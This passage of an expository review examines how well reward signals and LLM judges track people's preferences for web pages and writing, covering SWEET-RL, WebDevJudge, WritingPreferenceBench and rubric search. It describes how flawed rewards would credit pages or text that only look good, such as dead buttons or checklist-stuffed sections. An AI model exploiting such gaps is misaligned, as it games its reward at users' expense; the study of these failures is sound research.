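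| GPT-4o, in conversation | 78.1 | 50.0% |

Conversation alone raised the small model's similarity by 9.3 points, and SWEET-RL added another 5.3, bringing it almost to the level of GPT-4o, a much larger model. The improvement from conversation is expected, since the simulated user describes how each draft differs from the page it is scored against.

SWEET-RL leads multi-turn DPO by 0.8 points of similarity and 5.4 points of win rate. For each task, Zhou and colleagues compared the assistant's final page with GPT-4o's and gave the win to whichever had the higher CLIP similarity to the hidden page. They introduced the win rate to make the results easier to interpret. It contains no new information about quality, and because no people judged the pages, the larger lead is not evidence of human preference.

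The win rate is larger because it counts only which page is more similar to the hidden design, not by how much. An assistant whose pages were a thousandth less similar than GPT-4o's on every task would have a win rate of zero. When two assistants score nearly the same, small improvements can turn many narrow losses into narrow wins. The two measures can also rank assistants differently. The 70B model had lower similarity than the fine-tuned 8B model but won slightly more often.

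The 5.4-point gap amounts to 27 of the 500 tasks. If the two win rates were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.2 points, so chance could plausibly explain the gap. The comparison may be more precise than this estimate suggests because both assistants worked on the same tasks. The evidence for SWEET-RL's advantage is stronger in programming, where hidden unit tests decided success. SWEET-RL solved 40.4% of those tasks, and multi-turn DPO solved 34.4%.

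### A critic that knows the answer

In SWEET-RL, a *critic*, the second model that can see the hidden page, scores each turn separately. If the hidden page has its photograph on the right, for example, the critic can give a high score to the turn that moved the photograph there, even when a later mistake spoiled the final page.

The critic learns from pairs of recorded conversations about the same task. CLIP similarity decides which of the two ended better, and training then minimises

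$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_t A(o_t^+, a_t^+, c) - \beta \sum_t A(o_t^-, a_t^-, c)\right)$$

Here $A$ is the critic's score for one reply, $o_t$ is the conversation so far, $a_t$ is the reply and $c$ is the hidden page. The plus and minus signs mark the better and the worse conversation. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The expression gets smaller as the better conversation's total score rises above the worse one's. The pairs have no labels for which replies deserved the credit, so the critic has to learn from many pairs which kinds of reply tend to occur in conversations that end well.

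Training the assistant then uses recorded conversations and needs no simulated user. At each point in a conversation, the assistant writes 16 possible replies and the critic ranks them. DPO then trains the assistant to prefer a reply from the top half of the ranking to one from the bottom half. The finished assistant needs neither the critic nor the hidden page.

In programming, withholding the reference code from the critic lowered the success rate from 40.4% to 31.2%, below that of multi-turn DPO. Zhou and colleagues report this comparison only for programming. Because the design critic has to process images, it uses a new component that outputs a score directly, whereas the programming critic derives its scores from the probabilities of words. Using a similar component in programming lowered the success rate from 40.4% to 36.2%, so the design results may understate what the method can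 do.

The hidden page helps the critic distribute credit among replies, but CLIP's scores still determine which conversations receive it. The critic takes the pages as input, so it could in principle detect a misspelt button label. But if CLIP's scores don't depend on spelling, training won't teach the critic to take the error into account.

Zhou and colleagues also tried replacing the critic with a judge on the programming task. Llama-3.1-8B compared several candidate replies, with access to the reference code, and the assistant used the one the judge chose. This helped somewhat, but much less than the trained critic did. The researchers remark that length and format easily distracted the judge from whether a reply would help solve the task. This impression comes from reading examples of one small judge's verdicts on code, so it is weak evidence about judges of web pages, but it explains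 why they preferred to train a critic on measured outcomes.

### A customer with an exact page in mind

For the sake of reliability, Zhou and colleagues assume that the user wants one particular page. The grading is repeatable, but the simulated user is less dependable.

In the published conversation about the creative agency, the simulated user could see the hidden page every time it replied, but still described it inconsistently. Its description of the button's colour went from purple to blue and back, twice. It described the text as centred, then right-aligned, then centred, then left-aligned, then centred again. The assistant changed its page each time. At one point it noted that it still hadn't added the diagonal grid from the original request, and guessed that the user might ask for it later. The feedback focused on alignment and colour instead, and the grid, the most distinctive part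 of the request, was neglected.

The assumed customer is also unusual. Someone who already has a finished design would normally send it to the assistant, which would then have to turn a picture into code, the task Si and colleagues study. ColBench's user has the picture but describes it only in words. Rewarding resemblance makes sense for the few real customers who are a bit like this, such as a person trying to recreate a site from memory or a company with a strict house style. A more typical customer probably cares about two or three things, like the colour of the logo and the position of the sign-up form, and would accept almost anything for the rest. CLIP similarity can't distinguish those few things from everything else on the page.

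The reference page is not necessarily the best one available. When Si and colleagues asked people which page was better designed, the original or GPT-4V's attempt to copy it, the copy won in 64% of cases. Sun and colleagues asked separately about looks and about how clearly a page conveyed its message, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's copies beat the originals in 80% of judgments on looks and 63% on clarity. They suspect that their raters liked clean, modern templates better than cluttered real sites, and none of the raters needed the pages for anything. Still, a similarity score penalizes every departure from the original, including the many that seemed like improvements to the raters.

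Suppose the newsletter writer asks for a page where people who have lost their jobs can subscribe. The hidden target has a dark blue band across the top, a headline on the left, a photograph on the right and a yellow button underneath. One assistant produces a plain single-column page with a headline identifying the intended readers, a one-field form that works on a phone, and then a sample issue in large, dark type. Another puts the band, photograph and button where the target has them, but the text is pale grey placeholder Latin and the button leads nowhere. The second page would probably get the higher score. If the two pages came from two conversations about the same task, SWEET-RL would mark the second conversation as the better one and train its critic accordingly.

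Such reversals are likely to be rare while an assistant is still bad at the task. If its pages are half empty or have the wrong layout, getting closer to the hidden page will usually improve them. As training proceeds, a larger share of the remaining faults will be invisible in a 224-pixel image, and a gap of 0.8 points may then mean very little for the people who visit the page. A developer could add tests that need no reference, such as checking that the links work and the text has enough contrast. Those would catch the second assistant's dead button and pale text, but the first assistant would still lose points for its single column.

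## Do judges agree with people about web pages?

A language-model judge can grade a web page without comparing it to a hidden design. It can read the request and the code as well as look at a screenshot, so it could in principle notice a dead button that CLIP similarity misses. *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such judges prefer the same pages as people do.

### Real requests, new labels

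Li and colleagues took their data from WebDev Arena, where people ask for a web page, receive versions from two models and vote for one. They started with the published votes, which cover 10,501 requests, and kept 654 pairs after removing duplicates, unsafe or unclear requests and pages that failed to load.

They also dropped requests that called for little interaction. A language model rated each request from 0 to 10 on how much interaction it called for, and they kept only those rated 8 or higher. The rating instructions give "site for selling craft chocolate bars" as an example of a 5. The newsletter writer's sign-up page would probably have been dropped too, since it has only a single form. The test therefore leans towards small applications, such as games and copies of chat apps.

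Two of the researchers, both with a background in software engineering, used the pages in each pair and chose the better one or declared a tie. They worked from a *rubric tree*, a checklist with branches for the intention of the request, the page's visible static elements, and its behaviour in use. Each branch ends in yes-or-no checks, such as whether a book-review form has a field for the rating. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the trees from the text of the requests. A tree averages about 30 checks, only three or four of which concern intention. The researchers' guidelines were to put working functions ahead of looks unless the request was about design, and to use the tree to decide difficult cases.

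Li and colleagues then tested 17 models as judges, along with an agent built on UI-TARS-1.5, a ByteDance model that operates a page by clicking and typing. The table shows agreement with the experts' labels for some of these judges, with a tie allowed as a verdict.

| Grader | One page at a time | Both pages together |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 60.9% | 70.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.9% | 69.0% |
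| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.3% | 65.7% |
| Agent operating the page | 60.6% | – |
| People | – | 84.6% |

GPT-4.1 was the best judge in pairwise comparison, though it scored 14 points below people. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best at single-score grading. Always choosing the second page would have matched 42% of the labels.

Ties explain much of the shortfall. The experts declared 109 ties, and the paper's figures with and without ties imply that GPT-4.1 agreed on only five. On the other 545 pairs, it chose the page the experts preferred 83.5% of the time. The judge gave each page 13 scores from 1 to 5, and Li and colleagues counted a tie only if the totals were within one point of each other, so a looser rule would have produced more ties. The missed ties still matter for training because GRPO turns any gap between scores into an advantage, and the assistant would learn from differences that the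 experts didn't think worth counting.

### Scoring a page without seeing the other

All 17 models agreed with the experts more often when they saw both pages, by 5 to 16 points. The judge filled in the same 13 scores either way, so the improvement came from seeing the pages together. Giving a layout 4 out of 5 requires a stable idea of what a 4 looks like, which a judge doesn't need when deciding which of two layouts is better.

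Terminal rewards often come from scoring each conversation separately, as Suh and colleagues do, which is less accurate than comparing attempts side by side. On the pairs where the experts had a preference, GPT-4.1's separate scores failed to match it 30% of the time, compared with 17% when it saw both pages. If GPT-4.1 scored a group of attempts separately, the ranking that GRPO learns from would therefore contain nearly twice as many errors. The real error rate may be higher, because attempts by a single assistant are usually more alike than these pairs from two models.

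Comparing every pair in a group would take far more calls to the judge. A developer could instead show the judge each attempt beside the same fixed page, which takes one call per attempt, but Li and colleagues didn't test this.

Scoring single pages with rubric trees of yes-or-no checks recovered part of the loss. GPT-4.1's agreement rose from 60.9% to 65.0%, and that of DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model, rose from 59.9% to 66.3%. The experts had used the same trees to label the pages, which may explain some of the gain. In pairwise comparison, asking which page was better worked about as well as any list of criteria.

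Single scores also depend more on the choice of judge. When two models scored each page on its own, they usually reached the same verdict on 50% to 65% of the pairs. When they compared the pages directly, they mostly agreed on more than 75%. Some of that agreement seems to come from shared mistakes, which averaging the verdicts wouldn't remove. Two judges as accurate as GPT-4.1 would agree on a little under 70% of the pairs if their mistakes were unrelated.

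### What the requesters had chosen

Li and colleagues set aside the votes of the people who requested the pages. They considered these votes unreliable because users applied different standards, nobody checked the results, and one option, a tie in which both pages were bad, was ambiguous. To measure the problem, two experts judged 100 of the pairs again without a rubric. Annotators then judged 50 pairs with a rubric.

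| Whose verdicts | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and requester, no rubric | 53.0% | 77.4% |
| Two experts, no rubric | 65.0% | 91.3% |
| Annotators with a human-written rubric | 92.0% | 95.5% |
| Annotators with a model-written rubric | 90.0% | 95.1% |

Li and colleagues point out that agreement of over 80% is far above the 63% that Zheng and colleagues found between people on MT-Bench, but the people in the MT-Bench study had no rubric. The comparable figure for web pages without a rubric is 65.0%, so people seem to find it about as hard to agree on web pages as on chat answers.

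The rubric mostly affected whether the experts called a tie or thought a difference was big enough to count. When both had a preference, they already chose the same page 91.3% of the time without the rubric, and the rubric raised this only to 95.5%.

That 91.3% is also the best reason to regard the requesters' votes as noisy, because two people who used the pages carefully nearly always preferred the same one, even without a checklist. A requester voted once, perhaps after a glance, and may have chosen a page whose main button did nothing. If every pair has one right answer, the figures without ties are consistent with experts choosing wrongly about 5% of the time and requesters about 20%. On this view, the rubric makes people look at everything before they decide.

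But the same figures could also mean that careful requesters wanted something different in a fifth of cases. A rubric written from the request alone can't include what the requester left out. If the newsletter writer didn't mention that her readers had lost their jobs, the rubric wouldn't cover whether the page was suitable for them. When two people using the same checklist agree, that shows the checklist is easy to apply, but it may still contain the wrong items. Two people told to prefer the page with more buttons would also agree almost every time. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may reflect the biases of a particular professional group.

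The paper doesn't report how often the rubric-guided labels matched the requesters' votes. If the rubric had only made the experts more careful, that rate should have risen above 53%. Asking requesters to vote again a week later would be more informative. If they repeated their choices 95% of the time, random clicking couldn't account for much of the disagreement, and most of it would have to come from what the requesters wanted.

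*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar gap among programmers. In three coding settings, the majority verdict of several people matched the original user's choice in 83.3%, 66.7% and 70.0% of cases, and the best automated judges matched it less often. A majority vote cancels out much of the carelessness of individual raters, so the remaining disagreement probably comes more from the users, who may have been careless or had different preferences. The comparison used only 30 examples, so each percentage is uncertain by seven to nine points.

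Experts and requesters probably disagree partly because of carelessness and partly because of real differences in preference. The experts' labels are the better test of whether a judge can spot a broken page. But when a reward is meant to make an assistant useful to the person who asked, those labels are a substitute for that person's considered choice. When neither side declared a tie, experts without a rubric matched the requesters 77.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1's comparisons matched the experts' preferences 83.5% of the time. If the two kinds of disagreement are unrelated, GPT-4.1 would match the requester on only about 68% of such pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

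### Renamed headings and dead buttons

Some of the judges' errors come from failing to recognize a feature that does the required job under another name, rather than from differences in taste. Li and colleagues had told the judges to accept such features. One rubric asked for a row of stars to rate "Demonstration", and the page had one to rate "Presentation". People counted the requirement as met, but a model judge and the agent both rejected it. In another case of this kind, GPT-4.1 judged correctly, but DeepSeek-R1 and the agent didn't. A judge that makes this error penalizes an assistant for unexpected wording, much as BLEU does.

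Judges also have trouble telling whether a feature works. Li and colleagues built a separate set of 502 small tests, each with a page, an action and an expected result. People had tried every action and found that 279 worked. GPT-4.1, reading only the code, accepted 90% of the working features. The published precision implies that it also accepted about 43% of the broken ones. In most of the broken cases, an element was missing or did nothing. For example, a text field for editing a quiz question didn't allow editing. An assistant trained on these verdicts would often get credit for code that only looked as if it worked.

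The agent made the opposite mistake more often. It accepted only about 19% of the broken features but rejected 30% of the working ones, in one case because it failed to find a visible "regenerate" button. Both graders were right on 75.1% of the tests. When Li and colleagues added the agent's results to GPT-4.1's single-page checks, agreement with the experts rose only from 65.0% to 66.2%. They counted an interactive feature as working if either grader accepted it, so every broken feature that GPT-4.1 approved still passed.

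Adding screenshots to the code barely changed how often GPT-4.1's comparisons matched the experts', raising agreement from 69.6% to 70.3%. With screenshots alone, agreement fell to 60.6%. But a judge that depends on code can miss obvious visual failures. Dai and colleagues, who tested judges of pages rebuilt from screen recordings, found that a judge given only the code might give a high score to a page that rendered blank.

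Position bias affects only comparisons. When Li and colleagues reversed the order of the pages and asked directly which was better, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict on about 17% of the pairs, nearly always in favour of whichever page came second. DeepSeek-V3 more often favoured the first. Among the pairs with changed verdicts, the experts' labels included no more ties than wins or losses. That may be why the usual remedy, judging in both orders and recording a tie when the verdicts conflict, didn't help. With the 13-score form, it lowered GPT-4.1's agreement from 70.3% to 68.3%. Judging in both orders could still be worth the extra calls in training, because it would stop an attempt from winning just by its place in the prompt.

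### Newer models and different questions

Developers have released much stronger models since this test. Five studies from 2026 examine newer judges of interfaces, but none repeats the *WebDevJudge* comparison. The people who checked these judges were experts or reviewers who hadn't asked for the pages.

Dai and colleagues reported the highest agreement. Their judges graded how faithfully a page recreated a reference video, and five interface experts compared pairs of pages on 50 tasks. Without a rubric, three judges matched the experts' consensus between 56% and 76% of the time, depending on the model and whether it received code, video or both. With a list of yes-or-no checks for each video, the range was 68% to 96%. The 96% reported in the paper's abstract is the result for one judge, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5, when it received both code and video. The three judges averaged 86.7% in that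 setting.

The rubric also spread out the scores, which were high and tightly bunched without it. This makes them more useful as a terminal reward, since noise can decide the ranking when scores are bunched. But the rubric's checks came from a description of the finished design, so the high agreement applies to judging how accurately a page copies that design. Kimi-K2.5 also judged the main ranking of 19 models, where its own pages came first with 79.1 points, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 78.5. A lead that small could reflect a preference for its own pages.

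In *AUV-Bench*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had twelve models rate screenshots of web interfaces on eight qualities, including colour, layout and the fit between text and pictures. The models' scores agreed moderately with those of professional designers. In another task, each model saw a page beside a copy with deliberate faults in, for example, spacing or typography. It had to identify the damaged copy, name every affected quality and mark every affected region without false alarms. The best model did all of this in 24.7% of cases. A judge could rank two pages correctly without passing such a strict test, but a model that can't locate a spacing fault may also have difficulty choosing between two attempts that differ mainly in spacing.

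In *UXBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models operated web pages and wrote reports on the pages' usability problems, and a coding agent repaired the pages from each report. GPT-5.4-Mini then scored the repaired pages on seven qualities, such as navigation and recovery from errors. Reports by GPT-5.4 led to the largest average improvement, 0.22 points on a five-point scale, and those by Gemini 3.1 Pro to the smallest, 0.14. Six reviewers with design experience also rated the repaired pages, without knowing which model had written each report. Their ratings broadly agreed with the automated scores, but GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stood out more clearly, and some models with good automated scores did less well with the reviewers. Some reordering is to be expected, because the largest and smallest average improvements in the automated scores were only 0.08 points apart.

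The judges in *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, by Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026), decided whether written recommendations for improving the websites of banks and fashion shops were useful. They did not grade the pages themselves. Three experts rated 43 of these recommendations. GPT-5.4 at first approved 43% of the recommendations that the experts had rejected. A one-sentence instruction to be more conservative raised its kappa with the experts' majority verdict from 0.40 to 0.48. GPT-5.5 reached 0.59.

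Chowdhury and colleagues compare these values with a kappa of 0.72 among the experts, which the experts reached only after a debate that changed nine labels. The experts' independent ratings had a kappa of 0.38. The judges' results therefore look better against experts working alone than against experts who have discussed their disagreements. With so few recommendations, the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 is two or three verdicts.

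*LH-Bench* (2026) found far less agreement when it examined individual pages. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 graded pages that AI agents had built from designs in Figma, a design program. One expert made 135 side-by-side comparisons without seeing the judges' scores. The kappa between the expert and the judges was 0.08, barely better than chance. One person's choices are a limited basis for comparison, but the expert showed no position bias and rarely made circular choices (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A), so carelessness is unlikely to explain the low agreement.

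The judges and the expert did agree on the main division in the overall ranking of agent systems, though only the judges separated the top two. Averaging over many pages can make a judge useful for ranking systems even when its individual verdicts are poor. But a terminal reward has to grade individual pages, so a developer who checked only the system ranking could easily overestimate how well the judge would do that.

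## Do judges predict which story or essay readers prefer?

Judges agree with people about web pages partly because they notice faults such as dead buttons, but a blog post can be dull without containing any mistakes. In *Beyond Correctness*, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic graders can pick the text that readers prefer when neither has obvious errors. Their test set, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese.

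### Pairs that should differ only in taste

Two creative-writing instructors outlined writing tasks in 51 categories across eight genres: fiction, poetry, scripts, role-play, humour, non-fiction, functional documents such as cover letters, and promotional writing, including blog posts. Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full requests, which the instructors then checked. One request is for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cupboard. Twenty language models each wrote five texts per request. An automatic filter then removed about 15% of the texts because they had bad grammar, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the request.

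Eleven annotators with experience in evaluating creative work, four for English and seven for Chinese, trained for eight hours and then scored the texts from 0 to 3. A 3 meant original and good enough to publish, a 2 meant competent but predictable, and a 1 meant formulaic. Ying and colleagues kept a pair of texts if at least two of three annotators favoured the same one, the scores differed by at least a point, and the lengths weren't too far apart.

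These controls are looser than they sound. The preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. The medians are closer, at about 960 and 790, so a minority of very long texts accounts for much of the gap between the averages. The scoring guide also allows a 1 for awkward wording or for writing in the wrong language, and at least half of the rejected Chinese texts scored 1 or lower. The texts in some pairs therefore probably differ in basic competence as well as in how well they suit readers' tastes. That should have made the task easier for judges, and any tendency to pick longer texts would also have raised their accuracy.

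### Scores near 50%

Ying and colleagues tested 14 language models as judges, giving each model both texts and asking it to choose one based on creativity, style and emotional effect. They also tested seven reward models. Four are classifiers, which read a text and output a score directly. The other three, from a series called RM-R1, write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

Random choices would match the annotators 50% of the time. Over both languages, the prompted judges averaged 53.9% and the reward models 58.2%.

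| Grader | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 14 prompted judges, average | 55.5% | 52.0% |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro, best prompted judge in English | 68.7% | 62.5% |
| OpenAI o3-high | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Four classifiers, average | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | 81.8% | 73.3% |

The paper's abstract credits reward models that reason with 81.8%, but only one of them reached it, and only in English. The three average about 65% over both languages. Without the best one, the remaining six reward models average about 54.5%, hardly better than the prompted judges. (The classifiers' average is itself doubtful, because two of them have the same published English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.)

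Ying and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that predicting taste may require explicit reasoning. RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B also reasons before judging and is the same size as the best model, but it scored 25 points lower in English. Among the prompted judges, the correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy was only 0.08. Claude 4 Opus with extended reasoning scored 61.0% in English, below Doubao-1.5-Pro, which has no such mode. The best model's accuracy seems more likely to come from something in its training or its underlying language model, although the comparison can't isolate the cause.

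Some judges had consistent preferences that ran against the annotators', even though the average was near the 50% expected from guessing. o3-high agreed with the annotators on 42.0% of 600 Chinese pairs, nearly four standard errors below chance. Unless many of its answers failed to name a winner, it tended to choose the texts that the annotators had rejected.

Accuracy also varied widely between genres. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the annotators on 80.0% of English poetry pairs but only 34.8% of English script pairs. Among the classifiers, accuracy on Chinese poetry ranged from 18.2% to 81.8%. These extremes are weak evidence because the samples were small. The published percentages imply only 11 pairs of Chinese poems, so the lowest-scoring classifier got two right and the highest-scoring got nine. There appear to be 23 pairs of English scripts.

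The results for promotional writing are harder to attribute to chance. In Chinese, where the percentages imply more than 100 pairs, all 14 judges scored below 50%, and their average was 37.5%. In English the average was about 60%. The newsletter writer's post belongs to this genre. If she were writing in Chinese, a reward from one of these judges would more often favour the draft that the annotators liked less.

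Newer judges have not done clearly better. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, showed several models 263 of the pairs, each in both orders. Agreement with the annotators was 58.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 59.1% for GLM-5.1 and 52.7% for GPT-5.2, compared with 63.9% for Qwen3-32B, an older open model. The standard error is about three points, so the models' ranking is uncertain.

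A rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 57.2% but made little difference to the other three. On research reports in Chinese, a rubric raised its accuracy from 47.3% to 71.0%. It is probably easier to list what a research report should cover than to write down what makes a story good.

### Judges that agree with one another

Developers sometimes treat agreement among several judges as a sign that the scores are right, or average the scores to get a better one. Both practices can mislead, as they would have for the Chinese promotional texts, where all 14 judges leaned the opposite way from the annotators.

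Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) measured how far agreement among judges can be trusted in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. Three people and five language models rated each of 1,182 answers to questions about health, money and everyday life in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between two raters' scores.

| What they rated | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
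|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On the task quality rubric, which covers requirements that a rater can check, agreement between a judge and a person was 88% as high as agreement between two people. The figure was only 58% for linguistic acceptability and 66% for hallucinations (invented content), although the judges agreed with one another about as much as people did.

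Splitting a score into quality, bias and noise, as Wang, Hao and colleagues do, helps to explain this pattern. If $k$ judges score the same text, their average is

$$\bar{s} = q + b + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\varepsilon_j$$

Here $q$ is what readers value in the text, $b$ is a taste that the judges share with one another but not with readers, and $\varepsilon_j$ is the noise in judge $j$'s score. Averaging over more judges reduces the noise but leaves $b$ unchanged. The judges agree partly because of $b$, so their agreement alone can't show how much of the score comes from $q$.

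Mukherjee and colleagues express the distance between two sets of scores as an angle whose cosine is their correlation, so 90° means no correlation. They measured how far judges' scores and one person's scores were from the average scores of two other people. On task quality, the average of two judges was slightly closer than one person was (55.5° against 56.4°). On linguistic acceptability, one judge was 75.4° away and one person was 64.4° away. The researchers project that averaging an unlimited number of judges would only reduce the judges' angle to 66.5°.

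Averaging therefore removes most of the gap between the judges and a single person. The remaining difference is small and depends on a projection from five judges. But a single person is a modest standard, because averaging many people's judgments would also reduce noise.

The team trained three models on human ratings of a separate set of health answers. After training, the models used a wider range of scores, but the angle between their scores and people's scores hardly changed. The wider range would not help in GRPO, which rescales scores within each group.

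None of these answers was a story or an essay, and only one of the rubrics counts as objective. Classing hallucinations as subjective is odd, since facts can often be looked up. The judges may have done worse on that rubric because they lacked the facts, not because their tastes differed from people's.

### A warm email and a direct one

Judges and readers may see the same qualities in a text but disagree about which ones matter. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to choose between two responses to the same request, using 50,013 such pairs. The models also compared the responses on 87 attributes, such as warmth, directness and detail.

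In one case, a business development manager wants to email a partner company to say that the manager's team would like to write the first draft of a contract. One suggested email has several paragraphs about the collaboration and the benefits of the arrangement. The other makes the request in a few sentences. Fifteen of the 21 judges preferred the long email, while four of seven people preferred the short one. All seven people found the long email warmer and the short one more direct, as did every judge that gave a consistent answer on those attributes.

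The four-to-three majority is a margin of one vote, and the long email may have lost support because it is cut off in the source data. People also don't always favour the less warm text. When a user mentioned a plan to see *Batman Begins*, people preferred a friendly reply to a paragraph of facts about the film by five to one, with one abstention, while the judges preferred the facts by 12 to 9.

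Cao and colleagues describe a judge's priorities with a set of weights:

$$\Pr(\text{A wins}) \approx \sigma\left(b + \sum_i w_i d_i\right)$$

Here $d_i$ records which response has more of attribute $i$, $w_i$ is the weight of that attribute, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. Suppose that only warmth and directness matter, $b$ is zero, and A is the long email, which is warmer but less direct than the other. Its values are then +1 for warmth and −1 for directness. A judge with weights of 0.8 for warmth and 0.5 for directness would have a 57% chance of choosing A. Swapping the weights would lower that to 43%, even though the values for warmth and directness would stay the same.

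When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. This counts only comparisons where each judge gave the same answer in both orders. Agreement was much lower on some important attributes, such as factual accuracy (64.2%). Differences in priorities therefore explain only part of the judges' disagreements.

Fitting new weights to each dataset's preferences raised the judges' average agreement with those preferences from 66.5% to 72.0%, without changing the judges themselves. But wordier responses tended to win in one dataset and lose in another, so a developer who adjusts the weights still has to decide whose preferences to fit.

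### How much readers disagree

Low accuracy may partly reflect disagreement among readers. On 21 cases rated by Cao and colleagues' seven raters, two people chose the same response only 57.6% of the time. This gives the explanation some support, but Cao and colleagues picked those cases because the models had disagreed on them, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary pairs.

Ying and colleagues give no overall rate of agreement among their annotators, but their best result makes a rough estimate possible. Suppose a share $p$ of annotators would prefer the more popular text in a typical pair. A majority of three annotators then picks that text with probability

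$$m = p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

A grader that always chose the more popular text would match the labels with probability $m$, the chance that a label favors that text, and no other grader could be expected to do better. If annotators typically split 60 to 40, this limit is 65%. The best reward model scored 81.8% in English, which requires a split of at least 73 to 27. At a 73 to 27 split, another annotator would match the label with probability $pm + (1-p)(1-m)$, or about 65%, where $p$ is the share of annotators who prefer the more popular text.

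The calculation assumes the annotators chose independently and ignores the rule that scores must differ by at least a point. If that rule had in effect required all three annotators to agree, the minimum agreement expected from another annotator would drop to about 58%. The average prompted judge, at 55.5%, is below both minimums. Doubao-1.5-Pro, at 68.7%, may be about as good as another annotator, or well short of one if annotators agree more often than the minimum.

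Disagreement among readers can pull a judge's accuracy down towards 50%, but it can't explain accuracy well below that. The judges' 37.5% accuracy on Chinese promotional texts must have another cause, most likely a shared preference for qualities the annotators disliked. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that people rating the same answers agreed with one another more than with the judges, which suggests that disagreement among readers isn't the whole explanation.

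Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, go further and argue that human ratings are too unstable to serve as the standard for emotional-support conversations. They put the limit of agreement among human raters at a correlation of about 0.45, while five judges combined reached 0.84. Much of that difference comes from combining the judges, since individually they reached only 0.47 to 0.63. A taste shared by the judges could also produce a high figure. They also compared judges with people on recorded support conversations and found a correlation of only about 0.40.

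Averaging more readers' judgments would give a steadier estimate of which draft is most popular, but a writer may prefer a different one. If readers split 70 to 30 over two drafts of the optimism post, and writers' tastes divide the same way, a judge that always predicts the majority preference will choose the wrong draft for three writers in ten.

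## Judges that rank model prose above expert prose

Language models wrote every story and essay in the test by Ying and colleagues, so the judges compared only model-written texts. When one of the two texts was by an accomplished human writer, standard judges have tended to prefer the model's. A training group contains no human drafts, but this preference still matters because the qualities a judge likes in model prose also vary among the assistant's own attempts, and training makes those qualities more common.

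### Filling a gap in a published paper

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a 2026 report from Meta's FAIR laboratory, Li, Jin and colleagues tested judges on academic writing. They removed the abstract, introduction, related-work section or conclusion from a published computer-science paper and had a model write a replacement from the rest of the paper. The replacement had to be within about 15% of the original section's length.

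Li, Jin and colleagues had Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol write sections of papers and act as judges. In the pairwise test, the judge read the rest of the paper and both versions of the section, the model's and the expert's, then chose the better one without a rubric. A version won only if the judge chose it in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues recommend. The judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. Models often favour their own text, but each model also judged the other's work, so self-preference probably isn't the whole explanation.

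The percentages match 33 and 44 wins out of 52, the number of sections in the paper's small test set. The lower figure is therefore only about two standard errors above an even split.

Rubrics made the result more extreme. GPT-5.6 wrote a *meta-prompt*, an instruction for producing rubrics. A model followed it to write four to six weighted criteria for each missing section, and a judge scored each version from 0 to 10 on each criterion. The final score was

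$$\text{score} = P \cdot \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $s_i$ is the score on criterion $i$, $w_i$ is its weight, and $P$ is a length penalty. $P$ equals 1 for text between 88% and 115% of the original's length and falls to zero over a further 20%. Under these rubrics, the model's version scored higher every time.

The meta-prompt's instructions were to list the concrete claims, methods and results that a good section must convey, so the rubrics became checklists of the paper's contents. A model that put the whole paper into its introduction scored well, while an expert lost points for each detail saved for a later section.

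The same thing could happen to the optimism post. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to a personal story, practical advice, research findings and further reading. The newsletter writer spends most of her 400 words on her own story and scores 9, 5, 0 and 0, an average of 3.5. A draft that covers all four competently scores 7 on each and ranks well above hers, even if her readers would prefer hers.

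### Learning a rubric from expert writing

Li, Jin and colleagues propose a fix that assumes the published section is better than the model's. They look for a meta-prompt whose rubrics give the expert text the higher score.

Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, writes a competing version of each training section, generates a rubric and scores both versions. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, then receives the current meta-prompt, the average scores and a list of the examples with the judge's short reasons, starting with the examples where the expert did worst. It rewrites the guidance to widen the expert's lead, with an instruction to do so "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells". After seven rounds, the researchers keep the best version.

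The search used 32 sections from eight papers. Another 20 sections, from five papers withheld from Kimi-K2.6, tested the rubrics on new material. On these 20, the expert text initially averaged 3.4 out of 10 and the model's text 7.6. The expert text first scored higher in the fourth round, and the averages eventually reached 5.0 for the expert text and 2.7 for the model's. About three-quarters of the change in the gap came from lower scores for the model's text, and the expert text still earned only half the points.

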